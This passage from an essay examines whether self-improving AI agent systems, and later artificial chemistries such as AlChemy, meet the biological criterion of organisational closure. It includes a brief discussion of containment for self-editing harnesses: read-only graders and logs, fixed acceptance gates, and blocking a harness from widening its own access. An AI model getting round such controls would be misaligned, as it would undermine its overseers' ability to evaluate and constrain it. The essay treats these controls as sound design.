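Theorists of biological organisation have faced this problem with organisms. In *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, Montévil and Mossio (2020) distinguish historical and relational conceptions of identity. The historical conception identifies an organism by its descent from a common ancestor, which corresponds to the family tree. The relational conception is based on how the organism's parts are related, which is closer to the graph of kinds.

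DiFrisco and Mossio, in *Diachronic Identity in Complex Life Cycles*, ask what makes something the same organism over time. They require organisational continuity, an unbroken causal process that links one state of the organisation to the next, whatever happens to its material or functions. But a parent and its offspring also have this continuity, so they separate growth from reproduction by counting continuous organised systems. If the number changes, through division, fusion or both, one individual's history ends and another's begins.

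By this criterion, the full Hyperagents system reproduces. Before an iteration there is one parent, and afterwards there is a parent and a child, each of which can have further children. In the version without an archive, each new hyperagent replaces its predecessor, so there is only ever one. That version resembles a single individual that changes as it develops. So does Gödel Agent, an earlier system that Ren and colleagues mention, which modifies its own code while it runs.

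(The criterion counts organised systems, so applying it to hyperagents assumes that they are organised in the relevant sense. That is part of what a test of closure is supposed to establish. It can still show which versions would belong to one individual if any of them did.)

Grouping parts by kind is therefore easiest to defend in the variant without an archive, where the prompt, the editing tool and the memory each have one current version, as in the worked pipeline. This variant also did much worse than the full system, with medians of 0.0 and 0.116, because one bad change affects everything after it.

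In the full system, a loop of kinds runs through several generations, and theorists tend to keep such loops apart from closure. *Modeling mammary organogenesis from biological first principles* (2017) distinguishes two ways in which organisms repeat themselves. Their organisation involves a repeating circle of constraints, and the organisation as a whole repeats through reproduction. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) makes the same separation mathematically. It holds the rules of the system still at one moment, τ, and writes closure as

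𝒜^τ(φ) = φ

where φ is the state of the system and 𝒜^τ is everything the system does to that state under the rules at τ. The equation requires the system's activity to give back the state that made the activity possible. Reproduction is a second condition, which the theory adds later.

A single hyperagent doesn't do anything like this. While it runs, it rewrites a copy and leaves its own code unchanged, so its editing tool never repairs the memory or prompt it is running with. The agent it produces is also meant to differ from it. On this strict view, Hyperagents describes a form of reproduction, but one that doesn't pass on closure as reproduction in organisms does.

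Organisational theorists explain a trait's function by its contribution to the organisation that maintains the trait. Traits that serve reproduction are hard to explain this way because they seem to benefit a different organism. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno Bergareche (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, respond to a proposal to define such traits separately and argue that the organisational account can cover both types of trait. If an organisation can extend over parents and offspring in this way, then a hyperagent's editing tool, which only ever improves its descendants, could still belong to a closed set that spans generations.

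Some designers already treat a line of descent as a unit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that Ren and colleagues also describe, guides its search by a measure of a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. But sharing an ancestor doesn't make the parts of a clade's members necessary for one another.

*Conserving Functions across Generations* suggests a way to decide which inherited parts would belong to such an extended set. It defines heredity as the conservation across generations of constraints that are part of a closed organisation. Anything else that stays the same over generations belongs to the environment. By this definition, the frozen model and the evaluator are part of the hyperagents' environment, although every generation relies on them. An inherited memory tool would count as heredity only if it was part of a closed set, so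 it can't be used as evidence that such a set exists.

### Whether the parts need one another

Even on the generous view, the loop from prompt to editing tool to memory and back has to pass the deletion test. The first hyperagent had no memory, yet its descendants wrote one, so the prompt and the editing tool can work without it. Bash can replace the editing tool, since it can also change files. The original one-sentence meta prompt was enough to start every run. The evolved version of each part probably helps with the others, but the system once produced each of those without it.

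A dependence could still develop later. In a tool library, it matters whether one tool merely calls another or helped make it. In a meta agent, calling and making often coincide, because whatever the meta agent calls while it rewrites the program shapes the next version. Suppose a late hyperagent builds its meta prompt from the memory, and crashes before producing a child if the memory code is missing. If the meta agent must also keep revising the memory code for it to work, each would need the other, although neither did at first.

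The archive prevents this because every old hyperagent can still be chosen as a parent, including those from before the memory existed. If the memory disappeared everywhere, the later hyperagents would fail, but the harness could continue from an early one. The early versions are a fallback, like the default prompt in the worked pipeline. There would be no fallback if each child replaced its parent and the harness kept no older copies.

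Deleting everything at once can't distinguish a closed set from a line of descent. Promptbreeder would recover from this, but if somebody erased the whole archive in Hyperagents, including the first hyperagent, the algorithm would have no program on which to call `Modify` and the run would stop. The ring in the worked pipeline also failed to grow back. But a family of programs would stop in the same way even if none of their parts needed one another, just as a species doesn't return once its last members die.

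A better experiment would start from a late hyperagent, without an archive, and remove one kind of part. The harness would also have to remove that part from every child, because the meta agent might otherwise write it again. If the researcher removed the memory and the meta agent kept revising its prompt and editing tool for many generations, the memory would be useful but outside any closed set. If the revisions stopped, the researcher would still have to check whether they stopped because the memory had shaped them or because the program had crashed over a missing file. Running the program with an empty memory would help distinguish the two causes.

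## Self-Harness, where a model edits its own harness under a fixed rule

Hyperagents keeps an archive of old versions that it can return to. *Self-Harness* (Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without an archive. It uses one harness at a time, and the model working under that harness also proposes changes to it. The designers' acceptance rule then determines which changes take effect. Because the rule is applied after the model has finished writing, one could argue that every change depends directly on the designers and only indirectly on the harness the model used to write it.

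### How an edit enters the harness

The first harness is deliberately bare, with a short prompt, tools for files and shell commands, and a few one-sentence instructions, such as one to verify the result before finishing. The model can edit only one settings file, where it can rewrite these instructions, add subagents or limit the length of a run.

In each round, the frozen model attempts a set of held-in tasks, and the benchmark's tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. The evaluation system gives every failure three labels: what the tests finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to it, and the general habit behind that behaviour. Failures with the same three labels form a group. The labels separate runs that fail in the same way but for different reasons, and so need different repairs. For example, two runs may both end without a required file, one because the agent spent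 all its time exploring and the other because the agent deleted the file by mistake.

The same model, running under the current harness, then receives a summary of the groups, along with the settings it can edit, examples of behaviour to preserve and summaries of earlier proposals. It proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.

The evaluation system tests each proposal on the held-in tasks and on a second set of held-out tasks, whose records the model never sees. If Δin and Δout are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the rule for accepting an edit is:

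```
Δin ≥ 0,   Δout ≥ 0,   max(Δin, Δout) > 0
```

The system therefore rejects an edit that gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other. It merges all the accepted edits into the next harness and logs the rejected ones. If it accepts none, the harness doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on 64 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench-2.0, 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 180 tasks from AppWorld, which simulates apps for things like payments and music. Each model attempted each task twice. The table gives the overall pass rates with the first and final harnesses.

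| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 18.0% → 36.7% | 46.1% → 57.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.0% → 52.5% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 52.0% → 55.5% |
| AppWorld | 48.6% → 58.9% | 22.5% → 52.2% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

All nine final harnesses improved on both sets of tasks, but this is partly because the rule rejects edits that lower the number of passes on either set. The rule also uses the held-out tasks to choose edits, so they aren't an independent test. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), which gives a general framework for such systems, recommends a third set of tasks that plays no part in the search. The smallest held-out gain, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, is one more pass in 66 attempts. Selection is unlikely to explain the largest gain, from 41.1% to 77.8% for the same model on AppWorld.

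### One edit from failure to use

One Terminal-Bench task asks for a script, `extract.js`, that extracts data from a compiled program. Under the first harness, Qwen3.5 wrote the script but got errors when it tried to overwrite and edit it. After several more attempts it deleted the script and stopped, so there was no file to test.

One of the four edits in Qwen3.5's final harness deals with this kind of failure. It adds middleware, code that the harness runs between the model's steps. After a tool error, the middleware inserts an instruction to find the missing file and create it immediately. The instruction ends with "Failure to create the artifact is a terminal failure," where an artifact is a file that the task requires. Judging by the code, any tool error triggers the instruction, even one unrelated to a missing file.

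With the final harness, a tool error triggered the message during the same task. Qwen3.5 recreated the script, corrected the way it read the data, checked the output and left the file in place. Zhang and colleagues present the two runs as an illustration, so this task may not have prompted the edit. The middleware may also not be the only cause of the result, because another of the four edits adds an instruction to create a missing file within one or two steps.

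The message is a constraint on the runs it affects, because its text doesn't change during them. The model wrote it while working under an earlier version of the harness, and closure would need links of this kind.

### What the model can edit and what the designers lock

Shah and Kathrotia divide the editable part of a harness into four components:

- context and state, which determine how much of the earlier work the model sees
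- agent control, such as limits on the number of steps and the use of subagents
- the action interface, meaning the tools and the form in which their results reach the model
- verification and recovery, meaning the checks before an agent stops and the response when they fail

They want designers to keep the grading scripts, test suites and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. They also want to prevent a modified harness from giving itself wider access to files or networks than its parent had. The acceptance gate belongs to the loop around the harness, so it is outside the four components as well. Self-Harness fixes the model, the evaluator, the tasks and the rule, much as Hyperagents fixes its evaluator.

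The verification component is separate from the evaluator. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5 wrote the prompt for a subagent called `patch_verifier`, which reads the changes to the code, runs the failing test and reports the result. Its report can affect when the main agent submits its work, but the benchmark's own tests produce the score that determines whether `patch_verifier` becomes part of the harness.

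Shah and Kathrotia also ran a small experiment in which other models, mainly Gemini 4 Carbon, edited the harness of Gemini 3.8 Flash one component at a time. The gate accepted the edits to three components. It rejected an edit to agent control that raised the limit from 12 turns to 18. With the higher limit, the agent solved more of the development tasks but fewer of the eight validation tasks, and it exceeded the designers' limit of 110,000 tokens per task. With the final harness, the agent solved 16 of 40 new tasks, compared with 2 with the first harness.

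A comparison version had no gate and no token cap, and the model rewrote all four components at once. That version raised the turn limit to 28 and solved 17 of the 40 tasks, but used almost ten times as many tokens. The gate and the cap thus greatly affected the kind of harness that emerged, but the process could produce a working harness without them.

### What an edit depends on directly

An edit gets its wording at one step and comes into force at another. Because direct dependence allows no later production step, it matters which of these two features we consider.

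Suppose the relevant feature of an edit is whether it is in force. This seems a reasonable choice, because a message that never reaches the model can't shape a run. The middleware came into force when the system applied the acceptance rule and merged the edit, both by following the designers' code. The middleware would then depend directly on the designers and only indirectly on the harness under which Qwen3.5 wrote it. The same would be true of every other edit, so no edit would depend directly on another. They would all fail the first condition of closure, however much they influenced one another's wording.

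Now suppose the relevant feature is the wording. Qwen3.5's message works because it instructs the model to create the missing file, and that instruction was there before the rule was applied. The rule accepts or rejects a text but doesn't change it. If the earlier harness influenced the wording, the edit depends directly on that harness.

Montévil and Mossio require only one directly dependent feature, so the edit qualifies through its wording, as their enzyme does through the number of its molecules. Wording can count as a separate feature even though it has no effect until the edit is in force, because they treat an enzyme's shape and number as separate features even though shape has no effect unless an enzyme is present.

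Two other reasons support this reading. The log keeps the wording of rejected edits, and the model reads summaries of earlier proposals before writing new ones, so an edit may affect later edits without being adopted. The other reading would also rule out too much. In any pipeline, some of the designers' code has to load a prompt or tool before an agent can use it. If that step broke the direct link, no pipeline could have closure, even if its agents wrote all of its prompts and tools.

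The merge could cause a more serious problem if two edits changed the same instruction, because somebody or something would have to reconcile them. Qwen3.5's four edits to the Terminal-Bench harness change separate functions, so the system could combine them without rewording anything. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems in which a language model reconciles edits by rewriting the code. In such a system, the final wording would depend directly on whatever shaped the rewriting, and perhaps only indirectly on the harness that shaped the original edits.

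### Whether earlier edits are needed for later ones

The acceptance rule therefore doesn't rule out closure, but closure also requires the wording of an edit to depend on other parts that the model wrote. Most of the evidence in the paper concerns the influence of the frozen model, which is an external constraint. On Terminal-Bench, the three models began with the same harness and wrote different edits. MiniMax M2.5, for example, added an instruction to change course after 50 tool messages, whereas GLM-5 added one to make changes to the shell's settings permanent. This shows that the wording depends on the model, but not that it depends on earlier edits.

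An earlier edit could influence a later one because the model writes its proposals under the current harness. For the middleware this influence is probably slight, since its message appears only after a tool error and concerns missing files. An earlier edit could also change which failures are recorded. If an agent deletes its script, any fault in how the script reads the data stays hidden. Once the middleware prevents the deletion, such a fault may show up and prompt an edit that the model had no reason to write before.

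In one case, a later edit visibly builds on an earlier one. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5 wrote an instruction to check for changes to the source code before submitting. A second edit keeps that sentence and adds an instruction to run the relevant tests. The second edit therefore depends on the first, but Zhang and colleagues trace no dependence in the other direction.

The testing method also favours edits that work alone. The system tries each proposal separately on the current harness, so each edit accepted in a round has raised a pass count without the others from that round. Two edits that were useful only together would both be rejected unless the model proposed them as one, and the designers ask it to keep each edit narrow. Edits that relied on each other in use would not yet show closure, but they would be the natural place to look for it. Mutual reliance could still develop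 over several rounds if a new edit relied on an old one and the model later used the new edit to revise the old one.

A researcher could test whether later edits depend on earlier ones by having the model write all its proposals under the first harness, while the harness used for the tasks kept changing. If the proposals were just as good, the model would not need the evolved harness to write them. The failure records would still partly reflect earlier edits, so a second test would have to withhold the records too. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which mid-sized models proposed edits about as well as the strongest models, provided they could follow instructions reliably. If a much stronger model improves the proposals so little, a somewhat better harness may not improve them much either.

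### Whose standard determines what stays

Even if some edits needed one another, the designers' standard would still determine which ones stayed. This affects whether an edit has a function in the system. *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013) identifies biological functions with constraints that belong to a closed set. The heart has a function because pumping blood helps to maintain the organism, which maintains the heart. On this account, an isolated constraint has no function, even if somebody finds it useful.

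We can treat the acceptance rule as another external constraint, like the climate, which affects which animals survive even though they don't make it. We then set the rule aside and ask whether the middleware helps to maintain something that also maintains the middleware. In the run described above, the middleware helped the model to leave `extract.js` in place. But the script belongs to the task, and every task starts in a fresh environment, so the script does nothing for the harness. Only the record of the run could affect later edits, and there is no evidence that any later edit repaired or replaced the middleware. Treating the rule as external leaves closure possible, but it doesn't give this edit a function.

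Another reading is that the edits stay because they serve the designers' purpose, which is to pass more tests. This describes the middleware well. The rule would have admitted it even if it had made Qwen3.5 worse at proposing edits, as long as more tasks passed. The rule would also have rejected an edit that greatly improved the model's proposals but left the pass counts unchanged. If the middleware's message stopped helping, it would stay in the harness until the model proposed an edit that removed or replaced it and met the rule. By contrast, a heart that stops pumping soon decays along with the rest of the body.

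However, a system selected for somebody else's purpose can still have closure. Farmers have bred cows for milk for thousands of years, and a cow's heart and lungs still maintain each other. The farmer's standard explains why such cows are common, but each cow stays alive because of how its own parts are organised. In Self-Harness, the fixed rule corresponds to the farmer's standard, but there is no evidence so far that the system's parts maintain each other. This fits the view in Mossio and Bich's *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017) that closure is highly unlikely outside biology, although the paper predates systems like this.

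The designers could bring the two standards closer together. The Darwin Gödel Machine already discards any agent that can no longer edit code, so it selects partly for the ability to produce more agents. In Self-Harness, the rule could also measure how good the model's next proposals are under each candidate harness. Edits would then stay partly because they helped produce later edits, although the designers would still have chosen that standard and the edits might still not depend on one another.

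## Group-Evolving Agents, where agents build on one another's changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent has one parent, so a tool that one agent invents can reach only that agent's descendants. If the harness stops choosing parents from that branch, the tool spreads no further. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) instead had a group of agents produce the next group, so that each agent could draw on what the others had done.

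This allows a cycle in which agent A shapes the next version of agent B, and B shapes the next version of A. As with Hyperagents, the cycle appears only if successive versions of an agent count as one node. The cycle is closure only if the agents need each other's contributions, but most published results measure how much those contributions help.

### How a group produces the next group

The designers supply an initial agent, its tools, the prompts and the program that runs the search. These are all in the code that Weng and colleagues released, which builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine's code.

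In each iteration, the harness picks a group of parents from an archive. The experiments used groups of two. The harness ranks candidates by a combination of performance and novelty, which is how much an agent's abilities differ from the others'. An agent with middling performance can therefore become a parent if it is good at something unusual.

The parents' records go into a shared pool. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the pool contains changes to the agents' code, successful solutions to tasks and histories of tool calls. A language model looks for patterns in the pool and writes "evolution directives", which are instructions for changing the agents. For example, if one parent has a good debugging tool and the other a good procedure for running tests, the directives can call for both. The agents modify their own code accordingly, and the modified agents form the next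 group. The harness scores the new agents on benchmark tasks in stages.

The records are constraints on the writing of the directives, because the model reads the records without changing them. The directives in turn are constraints on the writing of the new code.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 68.3% |
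| Leading human-designed agent | 71.8% | 52.0% |

Both self-improving systems produced the same number of agents at about the same cost. The only baseline without sharing, the Darwin Gödel Machine, also chooses parents by a different rule, so sharing may not explain the whole gain.

### Borrowing and mutual need

Suppose agent A maintains a search tool, B an editor and C a test runner. In one group, every agent can also run shell commands, so it can search, edit and test without the others' tools. It borrows their tools to save time.

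In the other group, each agent lacks one ability and can get it only through another agent's tool. B needs A's search tool to find the code it has to change. C needs B's editor to edit files. A needs C's test runner to test its work, and the harness accepts only tested tools.

```
borrowing:    A ⇄ B    B ⇄ C    C ⇄ A
mutual need:  A → B → C → A
```

The first drawing has six arrows and the second has three, but the six show only that one agent helps another. A strict dependency graph of the first group would therefore have no arrows between the agents.

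Suppose each tool lasts one generation and the harness stops giving A's search tools to B and C. The table lists the agents that still produce a successor.

| Generation | Borrowing | Mutual need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, C |
| 2 | A, B, C | A |
| 3 | A, B, C | none |

In the second group, B fails first because it has no search tool. C fails next because B has made no new editor. Then A fails because C has made no new test runner, even though A lost nothing at the start. In the first group, scores might drop a lot, but every agent would still have a successor.

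### What agents achieved without sharing

The evidence so far fits the first group. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool functions that drove most of the improvement. Their best agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents, while the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had only five of the nine. The other four had appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but in branches that never passed them on to its best agent. Agents could therefore invent all nine without sharing, but sharing brought more of them together in one agent.

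The count of ancestors supports the same conclusion. Of the 60 agents in each run, 17 contributed to the best group-evolved agent and 9 to the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine. For the five best agents taken together, the counts are 18 and 16, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents drew on almost as many predecessors, but these were spread over several lines. A count of contributors can't show that any one of them was necessary.

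Weng and colleagues also list the changes that improved their three best agents. All three agents share the same first three changes, to debugging, core logic and test handling. Those changes account for 42 of the 60 percentage points that Weng and colleagues attribute to the best agent's changes. After that the agents differ. The best one revised its editing tools three times, and the third-best added tools for working on several files. The later changes may well depend on the shared ones, but nothing suggests the reverse.

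One experiment comes close to a deletion test. Weng and colleagues put bugs into an agent's code by hand, then either grouped the faulty agent with a healthy one or left it to evolve alone, and counted the iterations it took to repair the bugs. With a healthy partner, the repair took one or two iterations in each of five trials, with an average of 1.4. The lone agents also succeeded every time, but they took between four and six iterations, with an average of 5.

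*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent that failed a task can read the record of an agent from another branch that tried the same task. It looks for a habit worth adopting and writes its own version into its code. Starting from an agent that solved 50.8% of 60 Polyglot tasks, the full system reached 93.2%. With only this form of sharing removed, it reached 74.6%.

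That loss is large but uncertain. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither this form of borrowing nor the system's other new method, reached 77.9%. Oddly, it beat the version that lacks only the borrowing, so the scores probably vary a good deal between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repetitions. The more useful result for closure is that agents without the borrowing still produced much better successors. Even in the full system, an agent with no suitable record to compare can work from its own failure.

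The benefit of sharing is in doubt once the tokens agents spend are counted. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, compared populations of agents that could copy one another's skill files with populations that could not, counting every token that any agent spent. Each agent was rewarded only for its own tasks. With one model, access to others' skills raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points over the course of learning. With another, it cut the tokens spent on learning by a third. When both kinds of population spent the same number of tokens on learning, the sharing agents did not clearly outperform the independent ones with either model.

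Agents in this study copied skills, revised them and passed them on, but by the end most agents' skills traced back to only one or two of the population's first revisions. Jha and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in a simpler game, where agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs. In 93.2% of comparable choices with GPT-OSS-20B, an option copied from another agent was better than anything the recipient had found alone. Yet the population tried fewer options and earned about half as much reward per token. Copying can therefore help each agent but leave the group with fewer independent discoveries, so that agents are far from each supplying something the others lack.

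### An experiment that removes one agent's contributions

None of these studies removed one agent's contributions from a working group and checked whether the others could still produce successors. A researcher could do this with three agents, A, B and C, that have developed different tools by late in a run. The harness would keep A running but withhold its records from the shared pool. After every generation, the researcher would check whether B and C had produced children that ran, could edit code and still had the features B and C normally pass on. Benchmark scores would be a secondary measure.

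The three best agents' shared changes suggest that B and C might already have copies of A's tools. If they do, withholding A's records isn't enough. The researcher would also have to remove those copies and stop the harness from returning to older agents in the archive. Montévil and Mossio describe a similar problem in the body, where a single cell usually has a negligible effect on the organism and the constraint is the tissue that many such cells form. Similarly, a tool could be essential to a population of agents even though no single agent that carries it is.

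The experiment would also have to give the remaining agents many more generations than they normally need. If Weng and colleagues had stopped their repair trials after three iterations, the partner would have seemed indispensable, because by then every agent with a partner had recovered and no lone agent had.

A control group would receive extra records from B in place of A's, to check that any failure came from losing A's contributions and not from having a smaller pool. The researcher would then repeat the test for B and C. If only A's removal stopped the others, the group would be a chain that starts with A. Three removals, the control and an untouched group make five conditions. Weng and colleagues estimate that a Polyglot run costs $1,500, so five runs of each condition would cost about $37,500.

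In the present system, the agents would most likely keep producing successors. Every agent starts from the same initial code, uses the same frozen models and can write any kind of tool, so B could probably discover whatever A discovers. Agents are more likely to need one another if they have access to different things. If only A could read a company's sales records and only B could read its stock records, each could make something that the other could not, however many times it tried. The designers would have created that need by restricting access, but closure allows for external constraints of this kind.

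### Hunters, cooks and specialised agents

In Montévil and Mossio's group of hunters and cooks, each side depends on the other, but at least one does so only indirectly. For example, hunting maintains a cook's body only after further processes turn the catch into food and the food into tissue. Montévil and Mossio say a full account would need a more detailed description, which they leave for later work.

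In their terms, such a group has overall closure but not strict closure, because it divides into smaller closed sets that cooperate. Each person is one such set, since their organs already maintain one another.

Agents can divide labour in a similar way. *EVOCHAMBER* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with identical agents and gave them a stream of tasks from different fields. For each task, the harness assembled a team of three: the agent with the best record in that field, one with complementary strengths and one with little experience in the field. Because the agents worked on different tasks, they accumulated different memories, and four or five stable specialists emerged.

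When a team fails or its members disagree, the members compare their attempts and agree on lessons. The harness writes each lesson into the memory of every agent whose ability in that field is below the median. An algebra specialist can help a number theory specialist with algebra and get help with number theory in return. Removing this exchange caused the largest drop in the ablation tests, 10.8%.

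The agents influence one another, but these influences probably don't form a closed loop. The algebra specialist mostly receives advice about its weak fields and gives advice about algebra. The lessons it receives on number theory would have to improve its algebra before they could affect the lessons it sends back. Some lessons apply across fields and might do this. But each agent also writes lessons from its own tasks, so its memory doesn't depend on the exchange. The agents also began as copies of one another, and different agents became specialists in different runs, so presumably any of them could have learned any of the roles.

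In Group-Evolving Agents, A's records affect B's new code only through the directives. This indirect link is easier to deal with than the one in the human group. The directives are themselves constraints, so they can belong to the set, linked directly to A's records and to B's new code. The meat in the human group can't belong to the set, because the cooks use it up. So the intermediate steps alone don't prevent the agents from forming one closed system. The agents don't form one because they don't need one another.

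It doesn't follow that the agents are several closed systems, like the hunters and cooks, because each agent would have to be closed on its own. The tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents gave no sign that the parts of a single agent need one another. Zhaotian Weng and Xin Eric Wang, two of the developers of Group-Evolving Agents, told VentureBeat that after evolution "you deploy a single evolved agent". This shows that the agent can work without its group, as a hunter can survive without the cooks for a while. But the hunter's organs keep repairing one another, and nobody has shown that the parts of the deployed agent do the same.

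Montévil and Mossio also consider organisms that depend on each other directly, such as partners in a symbiosis. The two then belong to one larger closed system, but a researcher can still find the boundary between them by starting with a small volume inside one organism, enlarging it step by step and counting the dependencies each step adds. The number rises inside the first organism, collapses at its edge and rises again inside the second.

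A tester could do the same with agents by adding A's files one at a time, then B's. If the removal experiment showed that A and B need each other, a dip between the two sets of files would indicate two closely organised agents with a few links between them. Without a dip, there would be little reason to treat A and B as separate systems. At present there would be nothing to count, because the procedure counts only dependencies that belong to a closed set.

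## Programs that produce one another in artificial chemistries

In the agent systems, the frozen model could usually rewrite a missing prompt or tool without using the other components. Some older experiments have no such general-purpose writer. They start with a large random collection of small programs, called a soup, and let the programs act on one another in random pairs. Nobody gives the programs a task or a score. Researchers call such a simulation an artificial chemistry when the programs stand for molecules.

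### Expressions that collide

Walter Fontana and Leo Buss developed AlChemy, short for "algorithmic chemistry", in the early 1990s. In *The Arrival of the Fittest* (1994), they treat each molecule as a function and each collision as the application of one function to another. They write the functions in the lambda calculus, where any expression can take any other as its input. For example, `λx. x` returns its input unchanged, and `λx. λy. x` takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first.

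A run usually starts with 1,000 different random expressions. The simulation picks two of them, A and B, applies A to B and simplifies the result as far as possible. The simplified expression, C, joins the soup, and A and B stay in it:

A + B → A + B + C

The simulation then removes one expression at random, so the total stays at 1,000. Some expressions can never be fully simplified, so the simulation stops simplifying after 10,000 steps and treats the collision as having no effect.

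Under these rules, copiers usually take over. When `λx. x` acts on another `λx. x`, it returns a third, and random removal gradually eliminates whatever multiplies more slowly. Many runs end with a single kind of self-copier, and others end with a small group of expressions that copy one another.

Fontana and Buss then banned copying: the simulation ignored any product identical to either of the expressions that collided to make it. The soup now settled into what they call organisations, sets of different expressions that keep producing one another. The simulation continually removes members at random, and collisions between the remaining members produce them again.

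### A loop of two expressions

The simplest organisation they observed consists of functions that take several inputs and return one of them. Two of these are enough to form a loop:

```
F = λx. λy. x          takes two inputs, returns the first
M = λx. λy. λz. y      takes three inputs, returns the middle one
```

A collision supplies only one input, so it fills only the first slot. When F acts on another F, the second F replaces x. The result is a function that ignores its next input and then behaves like F. It takes three inputs and returns the middle one, so it is M. When M acts on anything, it discards that input. The resulting function takes two inputs and returns the first, so it is F.

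| Collision | Product |
|---|---|
| F acts on F | M |
| M acts on M | F |
| F acts on M | T, which takes four inputs and returns the third |
| M acts on F | F, which the simulation rejects as a copy |

F and M belong to a family that also contains T and longer functions of the same kind. Within the family, F appears only when M acts on something. M appears when F acts on F or when T acts on something. But T and the longer functions exist only because F produced them or their predecessors.

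The loop therefore passes the deletion test. If a tester removed every F as it appeared, nothing could produce longer functions, the existing ones would shrink to M, and M would produce only more Fs, which the tester would remove. If the tester removed every M, nothing would produce F, and random removal would eventually eliminate the remaining Fs. The loop meets the formal conditions for closure because F and M need each other, the dependence is direct since no later step reworks the product, and a set of two can't be split into smaller sets of mutually dependent parts.

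The loop also avoids the version problem that arose with Hyperagents, because an AlChemy soup contains many identical copies of F at once. Individual copies come and go, like ribosomes in a cell, while the rest of the set carries on. The organisation therefore repairs itself in place instead of reproducing.

When expressions A and B collide, both survive and a third appears, so the product seems to be made from nothing. Fontana and Buss say the rule can also be read as using up A and B while an outside reservoir supplies a new copy of each. Once an organisation had formed, they could switch to a rule that uses up B and leaves only A intact, which clearly makes A a constraint and B an input. The organisations could survive this change, although they were more vulnerable to chance losses. *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) notes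 that Fontana and Buss later proposed a version that conserves mass, but says that no experiments with it are known.

### Larger sets and mutual need

A second organisation appeared after Fontana and Buss also banned the expressions that make up the first. Its members form two families and behave like whole numbers. A collision roughly subtracts one number from another, so the larger numbers would disappear without some way to count upwards. The expression that behaves like −1 provides this, because subtracting −1 adds one. It belongs to the first family, which can't produce it without the second. The second family has no expression of its own that adds one. Fontana and Buss conclude that the two families coexist because they depend on each other.

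An organisation in AlChemy need not meet the conditions for closure of constraints. Fontana and Buss call a set self-maintaining if, for each member, at least one collision within the set produces it. A lone `λx. x` meets this definition because it produces itself. A member can also have several independent sources, so it may not need any particular one.

*Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) describes the typical outcome as a set of "mutually dependent lambda expressions" in which applying any member to any other yields a member. The second property is closure in the mathematical sense, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for closure of constraints. It is not necessary because F and M need each other even though their collisions produce T, which is outside the pair. It is not sufficient because a lone self-copier produces only itself but has no other member to depend on.

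Groups of expressions that copy one another are a borderline case. Suppose A copies B, B copies C and C copies A, and none can copy itself. Each depends on another, so the group meets the formal conditions. But A needs an existing B to copy, so it can't restore B once every B is gone. In the family of F and M, by contrast, any single kind of expression can rebuild the rest. The copying groups were also fragile, and typically collapsed to a single copier when Fontana and Buss added a few random expressions.

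At the next level up, two organisations can share a soup, held together by expressions that Fontana and Buss call "glue". Collisions between the two organisations produce the glue, which helps turn members of one into members of the other but can't maintain itself alone. Each organisation can maintain itself without the other, so in Montévil and Mossio's terms the combination probably has overall closure but not strict closure, like their group of hunters and cooks.

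### What the 2024 re-examination found

In *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) got the original code running on modern computers, repeated the experiments many more times and largely reproduced the results. In one run with copying banned, only four expressions remained after about 35,000 collisions, and they were still producing one another when the run ended at 500,000.

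These four expressions show why programs that produce one another may not all need one another. Of the 16 ways to apply one of the four to another or to itself, four would be copying and don't count, and the other 12 all produce members of the set. Each expression therefore has three sources on average, so removing one might still leave the others with enough sources. A tester would have to keep each expression out in turn to find the closed set, if there is one.

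Fontana and Buss had presented copiers as the normal outcome when copying is allowed, one of several points that Mathis and colleagues corrected when they re-examined the work. They ran 1,000 simulations that allowed copying. Many ended with only a few kinds of expression, but some ended with tens or hundreds. One held steady at about 380 kinds, even after repeated additions of random expressions.

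They then replaced a share of the expressions with the copier `λx. x` to test whether copiers could destroy these larger sets. Most of the soups survived even when they replaced 90% of the expressions. But they counted a soup as surviving if it contained anything other than `λx. x`, and the surviving set often bore little resemblance to the original. The test therefore shows that copiers do not easily take over an established soup, but it is weaker evidence that a particular organisation repairs itself.

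Two organisations that had evolved separately rarely both survived when combined. In 455 trials, both survived in about 5%, one displaced the other in about 27%, and neither survived in recognisable form in about 68%.

The results also depended heavily on how the simulation generated its first random expressions. The original method tends to produce functions with many inputs. When Mathis and colleagues used a method that produces expressions that branch more, the soup quickly collapsed into copies of `λx. x`, even with copying banned. These copies lasted because they were inert. When two of them collided, they could produce only another `λx. x`, which the simulation rejected, and a rejected collision removes nothing from the soup.

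### Byte programs that overwrite one another

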